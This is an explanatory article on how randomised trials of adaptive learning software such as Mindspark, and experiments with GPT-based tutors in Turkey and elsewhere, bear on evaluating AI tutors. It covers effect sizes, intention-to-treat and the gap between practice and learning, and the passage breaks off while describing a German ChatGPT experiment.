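# What Trials of Adaptive Learning Imply for Evaluating the Behaviour of AI Tutors

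## Adaptive software, AI tutors and how a trial measures learning

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches by conversation. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so a student can type any question or half-finished solution and get a written reply. Schools had already used other teaching programs for decades, including adaptive learning software, which estimates what a student can do and chooses the next exercise or lesson accordingly. Researchers tested a number of these older programs in trials, where they gave the program to some students but not others and compared the two groups' test scores. AI tutors have had fewer trials, and people mostly judge them by how good their replies look.

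Schools are using AI without waiting for evidence of its effects. In a 2025 survey, 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a brief from Stanford University. The school systems in New York City and Los Angeles moved in 2026 to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade gave Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

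### Three ways to fit teaching to a student

Adaptive learning software starts with a diagnostic test and estimates which skills a student has from her pattern of right and wrong answers. It then picks an exercise just beyond those skills, marks her answer at once, often with an explanation, revises its estimate, and repeats the process. Suppose a grade 8 student can add fractions only when the denominators match. The program moves her back to equivalent fractions, a topic from some years earlier, and returns her to grade 8 work as her answers improve. Examples include ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges, and the Indian program Mindspark.

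Remedial teaching applies the same idea without a computer. Teachers group students by what they can do instead of by grade, and teach each group the material it is ready for. For an hour a day, a primary school might regroup its children in grades 3 to 5, with those who can read single words but not a sentence in one room and those who can read a sentence but not a story in another.

An AI tutor generates its replies during the conversation. If a student types that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, adaptive software marks the answer wrong and shows a stored explanation. An AI tutor might supply 5/6, ask how the student got 2/5, offer an easier sum first, or even accept 2/5 as correct. Developers can change these behaviours through instructions and further training, and any of them may help or harm the student's learning.

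A recent trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Sierra Leone involved 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers built it into half of their mathematics lessons, and students worked in pairs towards objectives the teacher had set. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*, written by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's SCALE Initiative, summarises the trial.

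### Grading replies, testing students

Human or machine graders can evaluate an AI tutor's writing in hours, with no students present. They score its replies to a set of student messages on criteria such as accuracy, tone and whether the replies give the answer away. A rubric benchmark fixes the situations and criteria in advance so that different models' scores can be compared.

Replies that people like do not reliably teach. In a trial that Walker and colleagues list, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot scored lowest on comprehension and retention.

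The other way is to assign the tutor by lottery and later test everyone. Students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. They may be keener or further behind, or have a better internet connection at home, and a plain comparison of users with non-users mixes these differences with the tutor's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the teaching starts, so a later gap in scores comes either from the tutor or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance would plausibly produce.

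Researchers can randomly assign either individual students or whole schools to use a tutor. Assigning individuals gives a more precise estimate for the same number of students, but the tutor can also affect students who weren't assigned to it. A student without the tutor may get its hints from a neighbour, and a teacher who likes one of its explanations may use it with the whole class. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, calls these effects on untreated people spillovers in its lecture *Threats & Analysis*. When they help the comparison group, they make the tutor look less effective than it is. Assigning whole schools prevents most spillovers, but students in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood. A hundred of them therefore provide much less information than a hundred students from many schools, and the analysis has to allow for that.

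When a lottery isn't possible, researchers look for a comparison group as similar as they can find and adjust for the differences they can measure. This is called a quasi-experimental design, and its reliability depends on how closely the groups match.

The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the comparison group does. In another trial from the Stanford review, Chung and colleagues followed 770 Taiwanese high school students through a five-month programming course. All of them had the same AI tutor, but one group got practice problems in an order that adapted to their behaviour, while the other got them in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive group scored higher on an exam without AI. This shows the value of the adaptive ordering, but it doesn't show whether the tutor is better than no tutor. Taneja and colleagues compared a biology chatbot that used text and images with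 a text-only chatbot and with a simple search of the textbook. The chatbot with images beat the text-only one but not the textbook search.

### The offer and the use

Many students who get access to a program never open it. Suppose a district randomly assigns 1,000 students to receive a tutor and 1,000 to go without, and only 400 of the first group ever log in. At the end of the year, the students who were offered the tutor score 0.08 standard deviations higher on average (the unit is explained below). This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, and the average includes the 600 students who never logged in. J-PAL's *Data analysis* recommends using it to estimate what would happen if a programme were rolled out, since people will ignore the offer then too.

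Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of students who logged in gives an estimate of the effect on those students, 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.20. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US Department of Education's service for reviewing education research, sets out this calculation in its handbook. The calculation works when nobody in the comparison group has access to the tutor and the offer alone has no effect on students who ignore it. Comparing the 400 users directly with the 600 non-users would bring back the problem the lottery solved, because students who choose to log in may differ from those who don't.

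A district deciding whether to buy the tutor for everyone needs the 0.08, while a developer who wants to know whether the tutor helps students learn needs the 0.20, though that figure applies only to the sort of student who takes up such an offer.

### Effect size

Tests use different scales, so researchers express the gap between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

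effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ SD of scores

The What Works Clearinghouse gives the example of a reading test on which 39 students in a programme averaged 59.12 points and 41 students outside it averaged 54.34. Dividing the 4.78-point gap by the SD of 11.94 gives an effect size of 0.40, after a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow the bell curve, the programme would move the median student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to the 66th. By the same rule, **an effect of 0.2 SD moves the median student to about the 58th percentile**, which in a class of 25 would mean overtaking two classmates.

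An effect of 0.2 SD in a school trial is a good result compared with what most education programmes achieve. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the studies behind those labels were not about education, according to a post from the Center for Global Development. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) drew on nearly 750 randomised trials of education programmes and concluded that effects Cohen would call small are large for the field. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) calculated that 36% of effects on standardised tests are below 0.05 SD. The effect was 0.258 SD in the Sierra Leone trial and 0.15 SD for the adaptive ordering in Taiwan.

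A trial also needs enough students to estimate an effect reliably. In the reading example the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.22, so even an apparent gain of 0.40 could be chance by the usual standard. By the same formula, an observed effect of 0.2 needs about 400 individually assigned students to be statistically significant, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjust for earlier scores. Some experiments in the Stanford review are much smaller. Jain and colleagues found no significant gain from an extra planning aid among 20 programming students, but only an effect close to a full SD would have been significant in a group that size, so the aid may still help.

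### One student, four results

Maya, an invented student, spends a week learning to solve linear equations with an AI tutor. The last column gives the average for a comparison group that practised from a workbook.

| Measure | What Maya does | Maya, out of 20 | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice performance | Solves equations with the tutor's hints on the screen | 18 | 13 |
| Immediate unaided test | Solves similar equations that afternoon, without the tutor | 13 | 12 |
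| Delayed test | Solves similar equations four weeks later, without the tutor | 9 | 10 |
| Transfer | Solves word problems where she must set up the equation herself | 5 | 6 |

If Maya is typical of her group, an evaluation that ends with practice would show a large gain, one that tests students that afternoon would show a small gain, and one that tests them a month later would show a slight loss. All three results would be accurate, because they measure different things.

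Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before AI tutors. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what an observer can see during or right after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations unlike those in which the student practised. Performance and learning can move in opposite directions. Repeating one skill in a single sitting usually improves performance in that sitting, while spreading practice out usually does more for long-term learning. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, learners tend to take their performance in practice as a sign of how much they have learned.

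AI help widens the gap between practice scores and learning, because part of the score may reflect the AI's work. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) notes that once a tool can solve the entire exercise, it may take a separate task to find out what the student learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game with an AI's help and then alone. The help raised their scores while they had it but gave no reliable advantage afterwards. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 across 97 players). This doesn't prove that the help did harm, since the same pattern could appear if weaker players relied on it most, but it is a strong reason not to treat the assisted score as a measure of learning.

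### How much evidence there is

*The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that judged recent meta-analyses, which pool many studies and rate AI highly, to be fatally flawed. It therefore helps to count separately the studies that can show cause and effect.

SCALE has twice counted the papers on AI in K–12 education that provide strong causal evidence. In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found 20 that met this standard, none of them a study of students in American K–12 schools. The November update by Walker and colleagues covered 868 new papers published from October 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 201 had a randomised or quasi-experimental design, 97 reached human reviewers, and 32 met the standard. The total is now 52, of which 42 concern tools that students use.

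Five of the new student studies took place in American K–12 settings, and they are a mixed lot:

| What students used | Students | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tutor added to a maths practice platform | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | Randomised | No overall gain on a delayed test |
| Learn Your Way, an interactive AI version of a textbook chapter | 58 in high school | Randomised | Higher scores than with a digital textbook, at once and 3–7 days later |
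| Coursemojo, AI help with reading and writing | 2,045 in grade 6, in Tennessee | Quasi-experimental | About 8 points higher on the state test |
| Coursemojo | 2,771 in grade 6, in Texas | Quasi-experimental | 10.5 points higher on the state test, no significant difference on another test |
| Outside chatbots, on ALEKS maths problems | 3.2 million interactions, grade 5 to college | Quasi-experimental | After ChatGPT's release, about 25% lower odds of a right answer on supervised problems of the kind that are easy to paste into a chatbot |

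Only one of the five is a large randomised trial of an AI tutor, and its overall result on the delayed test is null. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026), the ALEKS study, examines what happened when students had chatbots available, whether or not anyone intended them to, and does not evaluate a tutor. More American results are coming from independent classroom evaluations that Accelerate commissioned during the 2025–26 school year. Accelerate has promised to publish a synopsis of every evaluation, including those with disappointing results.

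Walker and colleagues' main finding about students is that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, and those with AI knew more immediately afterward and a week later. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. However, students chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned a use, so the contrast between explaining and drafting is suggestive at most.

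The review also found that students often enjoy AI tools more without learning more. Its conclusions about design are less certain than they were in March, when Fesler and colleagues wrote that tools with teaching guardrails showed more promise than general-purpose chatbots. Newer trials conflict on this, and Walker and colleagues now say the evidence is unclear on which features matter most. The evidence also doesn't show whether gains last, because the American studies that found persistent gains followed up only three days to a week after the teaching.

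Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, summarized these findings for the news site Chalkbeat as "Most AI tools don't help students learn." That is blunter than the review, which reports gains in a fair number of trials and mostly criticizes their inconsistency and short duration.

SCALE searches mainly among preprints, so it can miss studies that appeared only in journals. More importantly, Fesler and colleagues left out tutoring software from before large language models, and the November update covers only generative AI. The 52 papers therefore exclude most trials of adaptive learning software, including some that ran longer and in poorer schools than almost any trial of an AI tutor so far.

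## Teaching at the student's own level

Several of those earlier trials took place in India and tested Mindspark, a program from the Indian assessment firm Educational Initiatives. India is a natural place to try software that adjusts to the student because many students there are years behind their textbooks, some much further than others. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, used Mindspark's diagnostic test to assess the grade level of students in 40 government schools in Rajasthan. In maths, the average grade 8 student worked at grade 4 level, and individual students ranged from grade 2 to grade 8. In Hindi, the average grade 8 student was two grades behind.

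Most of this spread lies within classrooms. In grade 8, differences between classmates made up 79% of the variation in maths levels, so a teacher with one textbook may face students five or six grades apart. Muralidharan and Singh suggest that automatic promotion is part of the cause. Indian schools move students up each year whether or not they have learned the material, and maths skills grow at about half the pace of the curriculum. Lessons that follow the textbook are then too hard for most of the class.

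### How Mindspark chooses the next exercise

According to J-PAL's *The Impacts of Computer-Based Individualized Instruction on Math Learning in India*, Mindspark follows the usual cycle of adaptive software, giving students a diagnostic test and then exercises that adjust as they progress. The test also adapts. A grade 8 student who fails the harder questions gets easier ones until the program finds something she can do, whereas an ordinary grade 8 test would only show that she can't do grade 8 work.

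Knowing that a student is at grade 4 level isn't enough to decide which skill to teach her. *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)*, a brochure from PAL Works (2026), an Indian group that promotes this kind of software, explains the usual method with two-digit addition. A student who adds 47 and 38 and writes 715 has added each column correctly but doesn't know what to do with the extra ten, so with more sums of the same kind she would only practise the same mistake. The software checks whether she understands tens and ones and can add without carrying. If carrying is the problem, it takes her back to grouping ones into tens, then reintroduces two-digit sums a step at a time.

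Placement of this kind is only useful if it is roughly right. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2017) checked Mindspark's placements against students' scores on an independent test. In both maths and Hindi, the average score rose with each step up in assigned grade level. The placements therefore tracked students' attainment on average, though some individual students may have been misplaced. Mindspark also used the placements to choose questions. In maths, very few questions came from the grade students were enrolled in, while in Hindi, where students were less far behind, a good share did.

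### The trials in Delhi and Rajasthan

The Delhi trial covered 619 students in grades 6 to 9 who had expressed interest in Mindspark's after-school centres. A lottery gave about half of them a voucher to attend. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) report that after 4.5 months the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi. These are intention-to-treat effects, and the researchers estimate that 90 days of attendance would raise scores by 0.6 SD in maths and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

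Few education programmes achieve that much, and this one did so in less than half a year. Strong and weak students gained about the same number of points, but weak students needed them more, since the bottom third of the comparison group made no detectable progress in maths or Hindi over the period.

Some questions on the final tests came from exams that Educational Initiatives had written, which might have favoured students who were used to its style. In maths, lottery winners got 10 percentage points more of those questions right than the comparison group, and 7 points more of the other questions. Familiarity with the style may have helped a little, but most of the gain remains when those questions are excluded.

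Other features of the trial make the result harder to apply to ordinary schools. The students were volunteers and had done slightly better than their schoolmates in the previous year's exams. They studied at the centres in addition to going to school. They also spent part of each visit in a small group with an instructor, who taught students of different grades and levels together and so couldn't tailor the lesson to any one student.

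Muralidharan and Singh designed the Rajasthan trial to test whether the software would work without these advantages. They sorted 80 government schools into pairs of similar size and chose one of each pair at random to get a Mindspark computer lab. About 6,500 students in grades 1 to 8 used the labs during the school day, in place of a quarter to a half of their usual maths and Hindi lessons. Where there weren't enough computers, two students at a similar level shared one. A local employee kept the machines running and helped students log in but did no teaching.

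After 18 months, students in the schools with labs scored 0.22 SD higher in maths and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than comparison students, who had improved by 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD. The labs therefore increased learning by roughly half in maths and two-thirds in Hindi. Remedial teaching by community volunteers in Vadodara and Mumbai had produced gains of about the same size in two years. The early gains in Rajasthan (0.15 SD in maths after four to five months) were less than half of those in Delhi, but the Rajasthan version cost about $41 per student in its first year, compared with $180 in Delhi.

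Some of the gain could reflect extra teaching time instead of better teaching. Many of the schools made up for lost lessons by taking time from other subjects, so students in grades 6 to 8 had about 25% more scheduled maths and Hindi than students in other schools. Muralidharan and Singh therefore looked separately at the grades where total time was the same in both schools of a pair. The effects in those grades were nearly identical, which suggests that an hour in the lab taught more than the hour of class it replaced.

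### Time on the platform

In the third year the programme cut costs by sharing each lab employee among three or four schools. Students' use of Mindspark fell to about half its earlier level. The developers saw this in the software's logs and worked with the schools to bring use back up, which took until November. Over the whole year, students used Mindspark about 15% less than the year before.

Gains in the third year also shrank, from an estimated 0.14 SD to 0.10 SD in maths and from 0.12 SD to 0.07 SD in Hindi. These figures are less certain than the main results because Muralidharan and Singh had to adjust for earlier scores to separate the third year's effect from that of the first two, and the drop is small enough that it could be chance. But they also found that students' gains rose in proportion to their time on the platform, and that the gain per hour was about the same in the third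 year as in the second. The simplest explanation is that the software worked as before and students used it less.

Keener students may spend more time on the program, which could distort estimates of how much each day of it helps. The Delhi data offer a partial check, because the lottery raised some students' attendance for reasons unrelated to keenness. An estimate that used only the lottery put the gain from a day's maths instruction at 0.017 SD. A comparison of students by attendance, adjusted for their earlier scores, put it at 0.018 SD, so keenness doesn't seem to have distorted that figure much. No such check was possible in Rajasthan, because the labs also changed how much ordinary teaching students received.

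Schools get a record of platform time for free, and Muralidharan and Singh recommend using it to monitor a programme as it grows. But platform time is a poor surrogate for learning, because it can show that a programme with known benefits is reaching students but not that a new programme has any benefits.

### How much of the gain comes from personalisation

The trials in Delhi and Rajasthan compared students who had the whole Mindspark package with students who did not, so they do not show whether teaching each student at her own level caused the gain. Mindspark also has carefully prepared explanations, immediate feedback, games and a great deal of independent practice, and any of these could have produced the gain.

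De Barros and Ganimian's *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?* was designed to isolate the effect of matching exercises to a student's level. All 1,528 students in the trial, who were in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government schools in Rajasthan, used Mindspark, but each was randomly assigned to one of two versions. One version offered only exercises for the student's enrolled grade. The other used the diagnostic test and offered exercises at the student's own level, including material from earlier grades. Neither the students nor their teachers knew who had which version.

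After nine months, students with the individualised version scored 0.05 SD higher on a separate maths test, a difference that could easily be chance. The true average effect plausibly lies between −0.02 and 0.13 SD. The estimated effect stayed near zero even for students who used the individualised version heavily. But students who had started in the bottom quarter of their grade scored 0.22 SD higher than similar students with the grade-level version. A gain of 0.22 SD for a quarter of the students would by itself raise the average by about 0.05 SD, so the other three-quarters seem to have gained almost nothing from individualisation.

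The schools were "model" schools, which teach in English and admit students by entrance exam. Their students probably differ less in level than those in ordinary government schools, so there was less for individualisation to correct, and de Barros and Ganimian expect the average effect to be larger elsewhere. About 29% of the students missed the final test, though in similar proportions for both versions. Testing several subgroups makes it more likely that some effect will appear by chance, and after a correction for this, the result for the bottom quarter is significant only at the 10% level, short of the usual 5%.

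Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that personalisation explains Mindspark's success. In the ordinary schools of the main Rajasthan trial, strong students gained about as much from the whole program as weak ones. If level-matching helps mainly weak students, the strong ones must have gained from something else, perhaps steady practice with quick feedback. A program's effect also depends on the teaching students would otherwise get. De Barros and Ganimian point to an earlier Indian program that raised scores in government schools but had no effect in a well-run network of non-profit schools.

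The Mindspark trials therefore suggest that students far behind their grade will learn more from material they are ready for. They don't show that an AI tutor will raise scores just because it personalises.

### Andhra Pradesh and "years of schooling"

The most striking figures come from the state of Andhra Pradesh, whose government introduced a different adaptive maths product, from the company ConveGenius, in more than 500 schools starting in 2019. The software follows the chapters of the state curriculum, tests students briefly at the start of each one, and supplies videos and questions on the earlier skills they lack. Schools are supposed to use it for two of their eight weekly maths periods. A team led by the economist Michael Kremer of the University of Chicago ran a trial and presented its results in September 2025. Students with the software gained nearly two additional years of learning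 in about 17 months, according to UChicago Center in Delhi's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025).

Muralidharan and Singh noted in October 2025 that the trial had no public working paper yet. The best first-hand account of its design is its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public list of economics trials. According to the entry, which the researchers updated in March 2026, they assigned 60 schools to the software and 60 to ordinary maths lessons, for a total of 120, although some press accounts mention 60. EducationWorld and PAL Works both report 14,000 students in grades 6 to 9.

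The effect size of 0.43 SD comes from PAL Works, which campaigns for such software. It is about twice the effect on maths in Rajasthan over a similar period. It is also well above 0.248 SD, the smallest effect the researchers designed the trial to detect, according to the first version of the registry entry, *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito, 2025).

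A few things in the registry need explaining when the paper comes out. The researchers registered the trial in January 2025, about a year and a half after it began. They gave the final test on tablets, which students with the software had used every week and the others had not. The team has since compared results on tablets and on paper to see how much this familiarity matters, but the entry gives no findings. The 60 schools with the software came from the hundreds where the government was already running the programme, and each school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the programme. It is unclear how that fits with a lottery that also produced 60 schools without tablets. None of this means the result is wrong, but it is a reason to put more weight on Rajasthan for now.

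"Years of schooling" is a conversion from standard deviations. It takes the effect, divides it by what the comparison group learned over the same period, and multiplies by the length of that period:

years gained = (effect ÷ comparison group's gain) × length of the period in years

PAL Works reports that the comparison group improved by 0.31 SD over the 17 months. At that rate, the effect of 0.43 SD is equivalent to (0.43 ÷ 0.31) × (17 ÷ 12), or about 1.96 years of learning, which matches the Chicago figure. The claim that students learned more than twice as fast comes from the same numbers, because students with the software improved by 0.74 SD in all, about 2.4 times as much as the comparison group.

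A "year" here is what a typical student in these schools learns in a year, which may be very little. If the comparison group had learned twice as much, the same 0.43 SD would have counted as one year instead of two. In the Delhi trial, the bottom third of the comparison group made no detectable progress, so the formula would divide by something close to zero and produce an absurdly large number of years for students at that level.

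A year of typical progress can also cover less than a year of the curriculum. If maths skills grow at half the pace of the textbook, as they do in Rajasthan, two years of typical progress raise a student by about one grade level. A grade 8 student working at grade 4 level who gains an extra "two years" would therefore move up to about grade 5 level, plus any progress she would have made anyway. Readers can compare trials better by looking at the effect in SD alongside the comparison group's gain.

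### Why school exams showed no gain

Students in Rajasthan who used Mindspark learned more maths and Hindi, but Muralidharan and Singh found no significant effect on their standardised school exams in grades 5 and 8 in either subject, with estimates slightly below zero. The Delhi trial had a similar result in maths.

The reason can be seen in the software's logs. During the second year, Mindspark gave grade 8 students in Rajasthan about 3.7 million maths questions, and more than 97% of them were below grade 8 level, but the exam covered grade 8 work. A student who could not subtract reliably at the start of the year but could work with fractions by the end had made real progress. If the easiest exam question was on linear equations, though, she would have got it wrong both times. Testers call this a floor effect, meaning that the test has no questions easy enough to tell weak students apart.

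Two results from Delhi fit this account. Students gained a little on school exams in Hindi, where they were less far behind, and the top third also gained on school exams, since their Mindspark exercises were closer to grade level. In Rajasthan the top students showed no such gain, perhaps because the labs replaced ordinary lessons that had been serving them fairly well.

A test can measure remedial learning only if it includes questions at the level taught. In Rajasthan, the researchers wrote a separate test for each grade, with questions that ranged well below it, and gave the youngest children oral questions so that poor reading wouldn't hide what they knew. They repeated some questions across neighbouring grades and across years, which let them put every student on one scale, so that a grade 8 student's rise from grade 3 to grade 5 work counts as much as a classmate's rise from grade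 6 to grade 8. They took the questions from outside sources because a test built from Mindspark's own exercises would partly measure familiarity with them. The Andhra Pradesh test also covered material from grade 2 up to the student's current grade.

With a test like that, researchers can also see where each student improved. In Rajasthan, the weakest third of students gained more than the strongest third on easy questions, and in maths the strongest third gained more on hard ones. One would expect this pattern if the program taught students at different levels, and it would not have shown up in a single total score.

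The flat exam results still matter, because exams decide who advances in school and time spent on grade 4 fractions is taken from the grade 8 syllabus. The researchers left grades 9 and 10 out of the trial because students in those years face exams with serious consequences. Teachers in the Rajasthan schools seem to have understood the trade-off. Nearly all found Mindspark useful, mostly for helping students understand concepts and much less for exams. An evaluation of remedial teaching should include both kinds of test and state beforehand which one the programme is meant to improve.

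### What to check in an AI tutor

Mindspark chooses the topic, and the student does the exercise on the screen. With an AI tutor, the student usually chooses the topic, and her question is likely to come from this week's homework, which is set at her grade level. Suppose a grade 8 class has to solve x/2 + x/3 = 10, and four students each ask an AI tutor how to do it. An earlier test has shown what each of them can and can't do.

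| What the earlier test showed | Usual grade of the missing skill | Help that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has all the earlier skills but made a slip | None missing | Stay with the equation and look for the slip |
| Can't add fractions with different denominators | 5 | Work on 1/2 + 1/3, then return to the equation |
| Doesn't know that 1/2 equals 3/6 | 4 | Work on equal fractions, then 1/2 + 1/3, then the equation |
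| Is unsure of the times tables | 3 | Practise multiples of 2 and 3 before any fractions |

The four students may type exactly the same message, so nobody can tell from the message which reply is right. The tutor has to ask a question first, such as what 1/2 + 1/3 is, and follow up on the answer. The evaluator has to know each student's level already, from a test the tutor had no part in.

With that information, evaluators can score whether the tutor finds the missing skill. They count how many students with a gap end up working on the skill the earlier test identified, and how many students without a gap the tutor sends back needlessly. Evaluators need both counts because a tutor that started everyone on times tables would reach many of the gaps but waste the other students' time.

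Evaluators can then check whether the tutor teaches at the student's tested level or only mentions it. Educational Initiatives labels every Mindspark question with a grade, which is how Muralidharan and Singh knew that 97% were below grade 8. Evaluators can label an AI tutor's questions and worked examples this way and compare them with each student's tested level. A tutor that adjusts will give students at grade 4 level mostly grade 4 and 5 material, and give students at grade 7 level harder work. A tutor that simply answers what it is asked will give all of them grade 8 material.

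A student who resists easier work is a harder case. She may write that her teacher wants this equation by tomorrow and that she doesn't need baby questions. Helping only with the equation will get her homework done, but she may stop using the tutor if it insists on times tables. The Andhra Pradesh software suggests a compromise, since it begins with the chapter the class is studying, goes back to the missing skill and then returns to the chapter. A student who can't add fractions would spend ten minutes on 1/2 + 1/3 as a step towards her equation. Evaluators can include this kind of protest in a standard script and record whether the tutor still reaches the missing skill.

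The Andhra Pradesh researchers ran a separate experiment to test how far back a tutor should go when a student can't do a problem. They randomly assigned students to two versions of the software, one that went back up to three or four grades and one that went back one grade at most. In preliminary results, students whose version went further back scored about 0.2 SD higher. But the scores came from the software's own assessments, and those students had also spent more time practising remedial material, so an independent test might show a smaller difference. Still, the result suggests that a tutor that never goes back more than one grade may not go back far enough.

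These checks concern only the tutor's behaviour. The best model for testing whether that behaviour helps students learn is the experiment by de Barros and Ganimian. A trial modelled on it would give every student the same AI tutor, instruct it to stay at grade level for a random half, and later test everyone, without the tutor, on questions from several grades. The gains in the original experiment were confined to the weakest students, so an average over a whole class could easily miss the effect. Detecting 0.2 SD in the bottom quarter of a mixed group would take about 1,600 students, since that quarter alone must include about 400. Recruiting only students already known to be well behind would reduce the total to about 400, but the result would not show whether other students benefit.

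## Giving the answer

An AI tutor can also skip the diagnosis and solve the equation. For x/2 + x/3 = 10, it would multiply both sides by 6, get 3x + 2x = 60 and report that x = 12. A student who copies this into her homework gets full marks in a few seconds, but she misses much of the learning that comes from attempting the problem herself.

To solve the equation herself, she would have to remember how to handle unlike denominators. Recalling something helps people remember it later more than rereading it does. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the students who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week.

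She might also get the equation wrong. A common mistake is to add the numerators and add the denominators, which turns the left side into 2x/5 and gives x = 25. If she puts 25 back into the equation, the left side comes to nearly 21 instead of 10, and she can see that something is wrong with her fractions. If she copies a solution instead, she doesn't discover that gap, and her teacher sees only a correct answer.

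Finally, a clear solution is easy to follow, so a student who reads one will probably think she could have written it. But following a step takes less skill than choosing it, and if she thinks she has learned the topic, she has little reason to keep practising.

### Plain GPT-4 against a tutor that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether this happens in real classrooms. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey, attended four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without AI. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

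The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. One group had its textbook and notes. Another had a laptop with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, which would usually solve a problem when asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The table shows scores out of 100. The score for each GPT group is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

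| Condition | Practice | Exam without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The percentages are large partly because the scores were low to begin with. The 17% is a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. That is still a substantial harm, as large as the gain from 18 months of Mindspark in Rajasthan, but the exam came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure whether the loss lasted.

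GPT-4 often got these problems wrong in 2023. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. The exam results give little sign that these mistakes misled students. On problems where GPT Base often reasoned wrongly, its users did worse in practice but no worse than expected on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although a high school student reading the solution should catch an arithmetic slip more easily. Both patterns suggest that students were copying. If so, a more accurate model would not stop this, because students would have even more reason to copy from it.

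### What the guardrails changed

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both tools. GPT Base had to tutor the student but also follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who wanted the answer usually got it. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's work so far before helping, and to start by giving as little information as possible. It could explain a mistake or supply the next step, but not the whole solution. If a student gave a correct answer without any guidance, it had to ask her to explain it.

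GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to each. Teachers at the school wrote this material. The two tools therefore differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld, and we can't tell from the trial how much each difference mattered. Students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with it than students did with GPT Base. Over the four sessions, GPT Tutor users also became more likely to offer their own attempts or ask for help with a step, while most GPT Base users kept asking for answers.

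The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but they did not produce a gain. The GPT Tutor group earned more than twice as many marks in practice as the textbook group, but scored 0.4 points lower on the exam. The true difference in exam scores plausibly lies between 3 points below and 2 points above, and even 2 points would be less than 0.1 SD. One plausible reason for the lack of gain is that the hints still did part of the students' work, since GPT Tutor could supply the next step whenever a student was stuck.

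The same result looks like a success when compared with GPT Base, whose users scored 5 points (0.18 SD) lower on the exam than GPT Tutor's users. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) includes that figure among the gains from steering students towards better uses of AI. It is the right figure for a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot, or for a school whose students will use a plain chatbot anyway. A school deciding whether to introduce AI into lessons that have none should look at the comparison with the textbook, which shows no gain.

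The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Asking for solutions, asking for explanations

GPT Tutor did not let students choose how much help to get. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) studied what students did when they had that choice. In two laboratory experiments at a German university, students with little or no programming experience spent 45 minutes on an introduction to Python, made up of 24 short explanations, each followed by an exercise. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT during the lesson. All students took a 20-question test without ChatGPT before and after the lesson.

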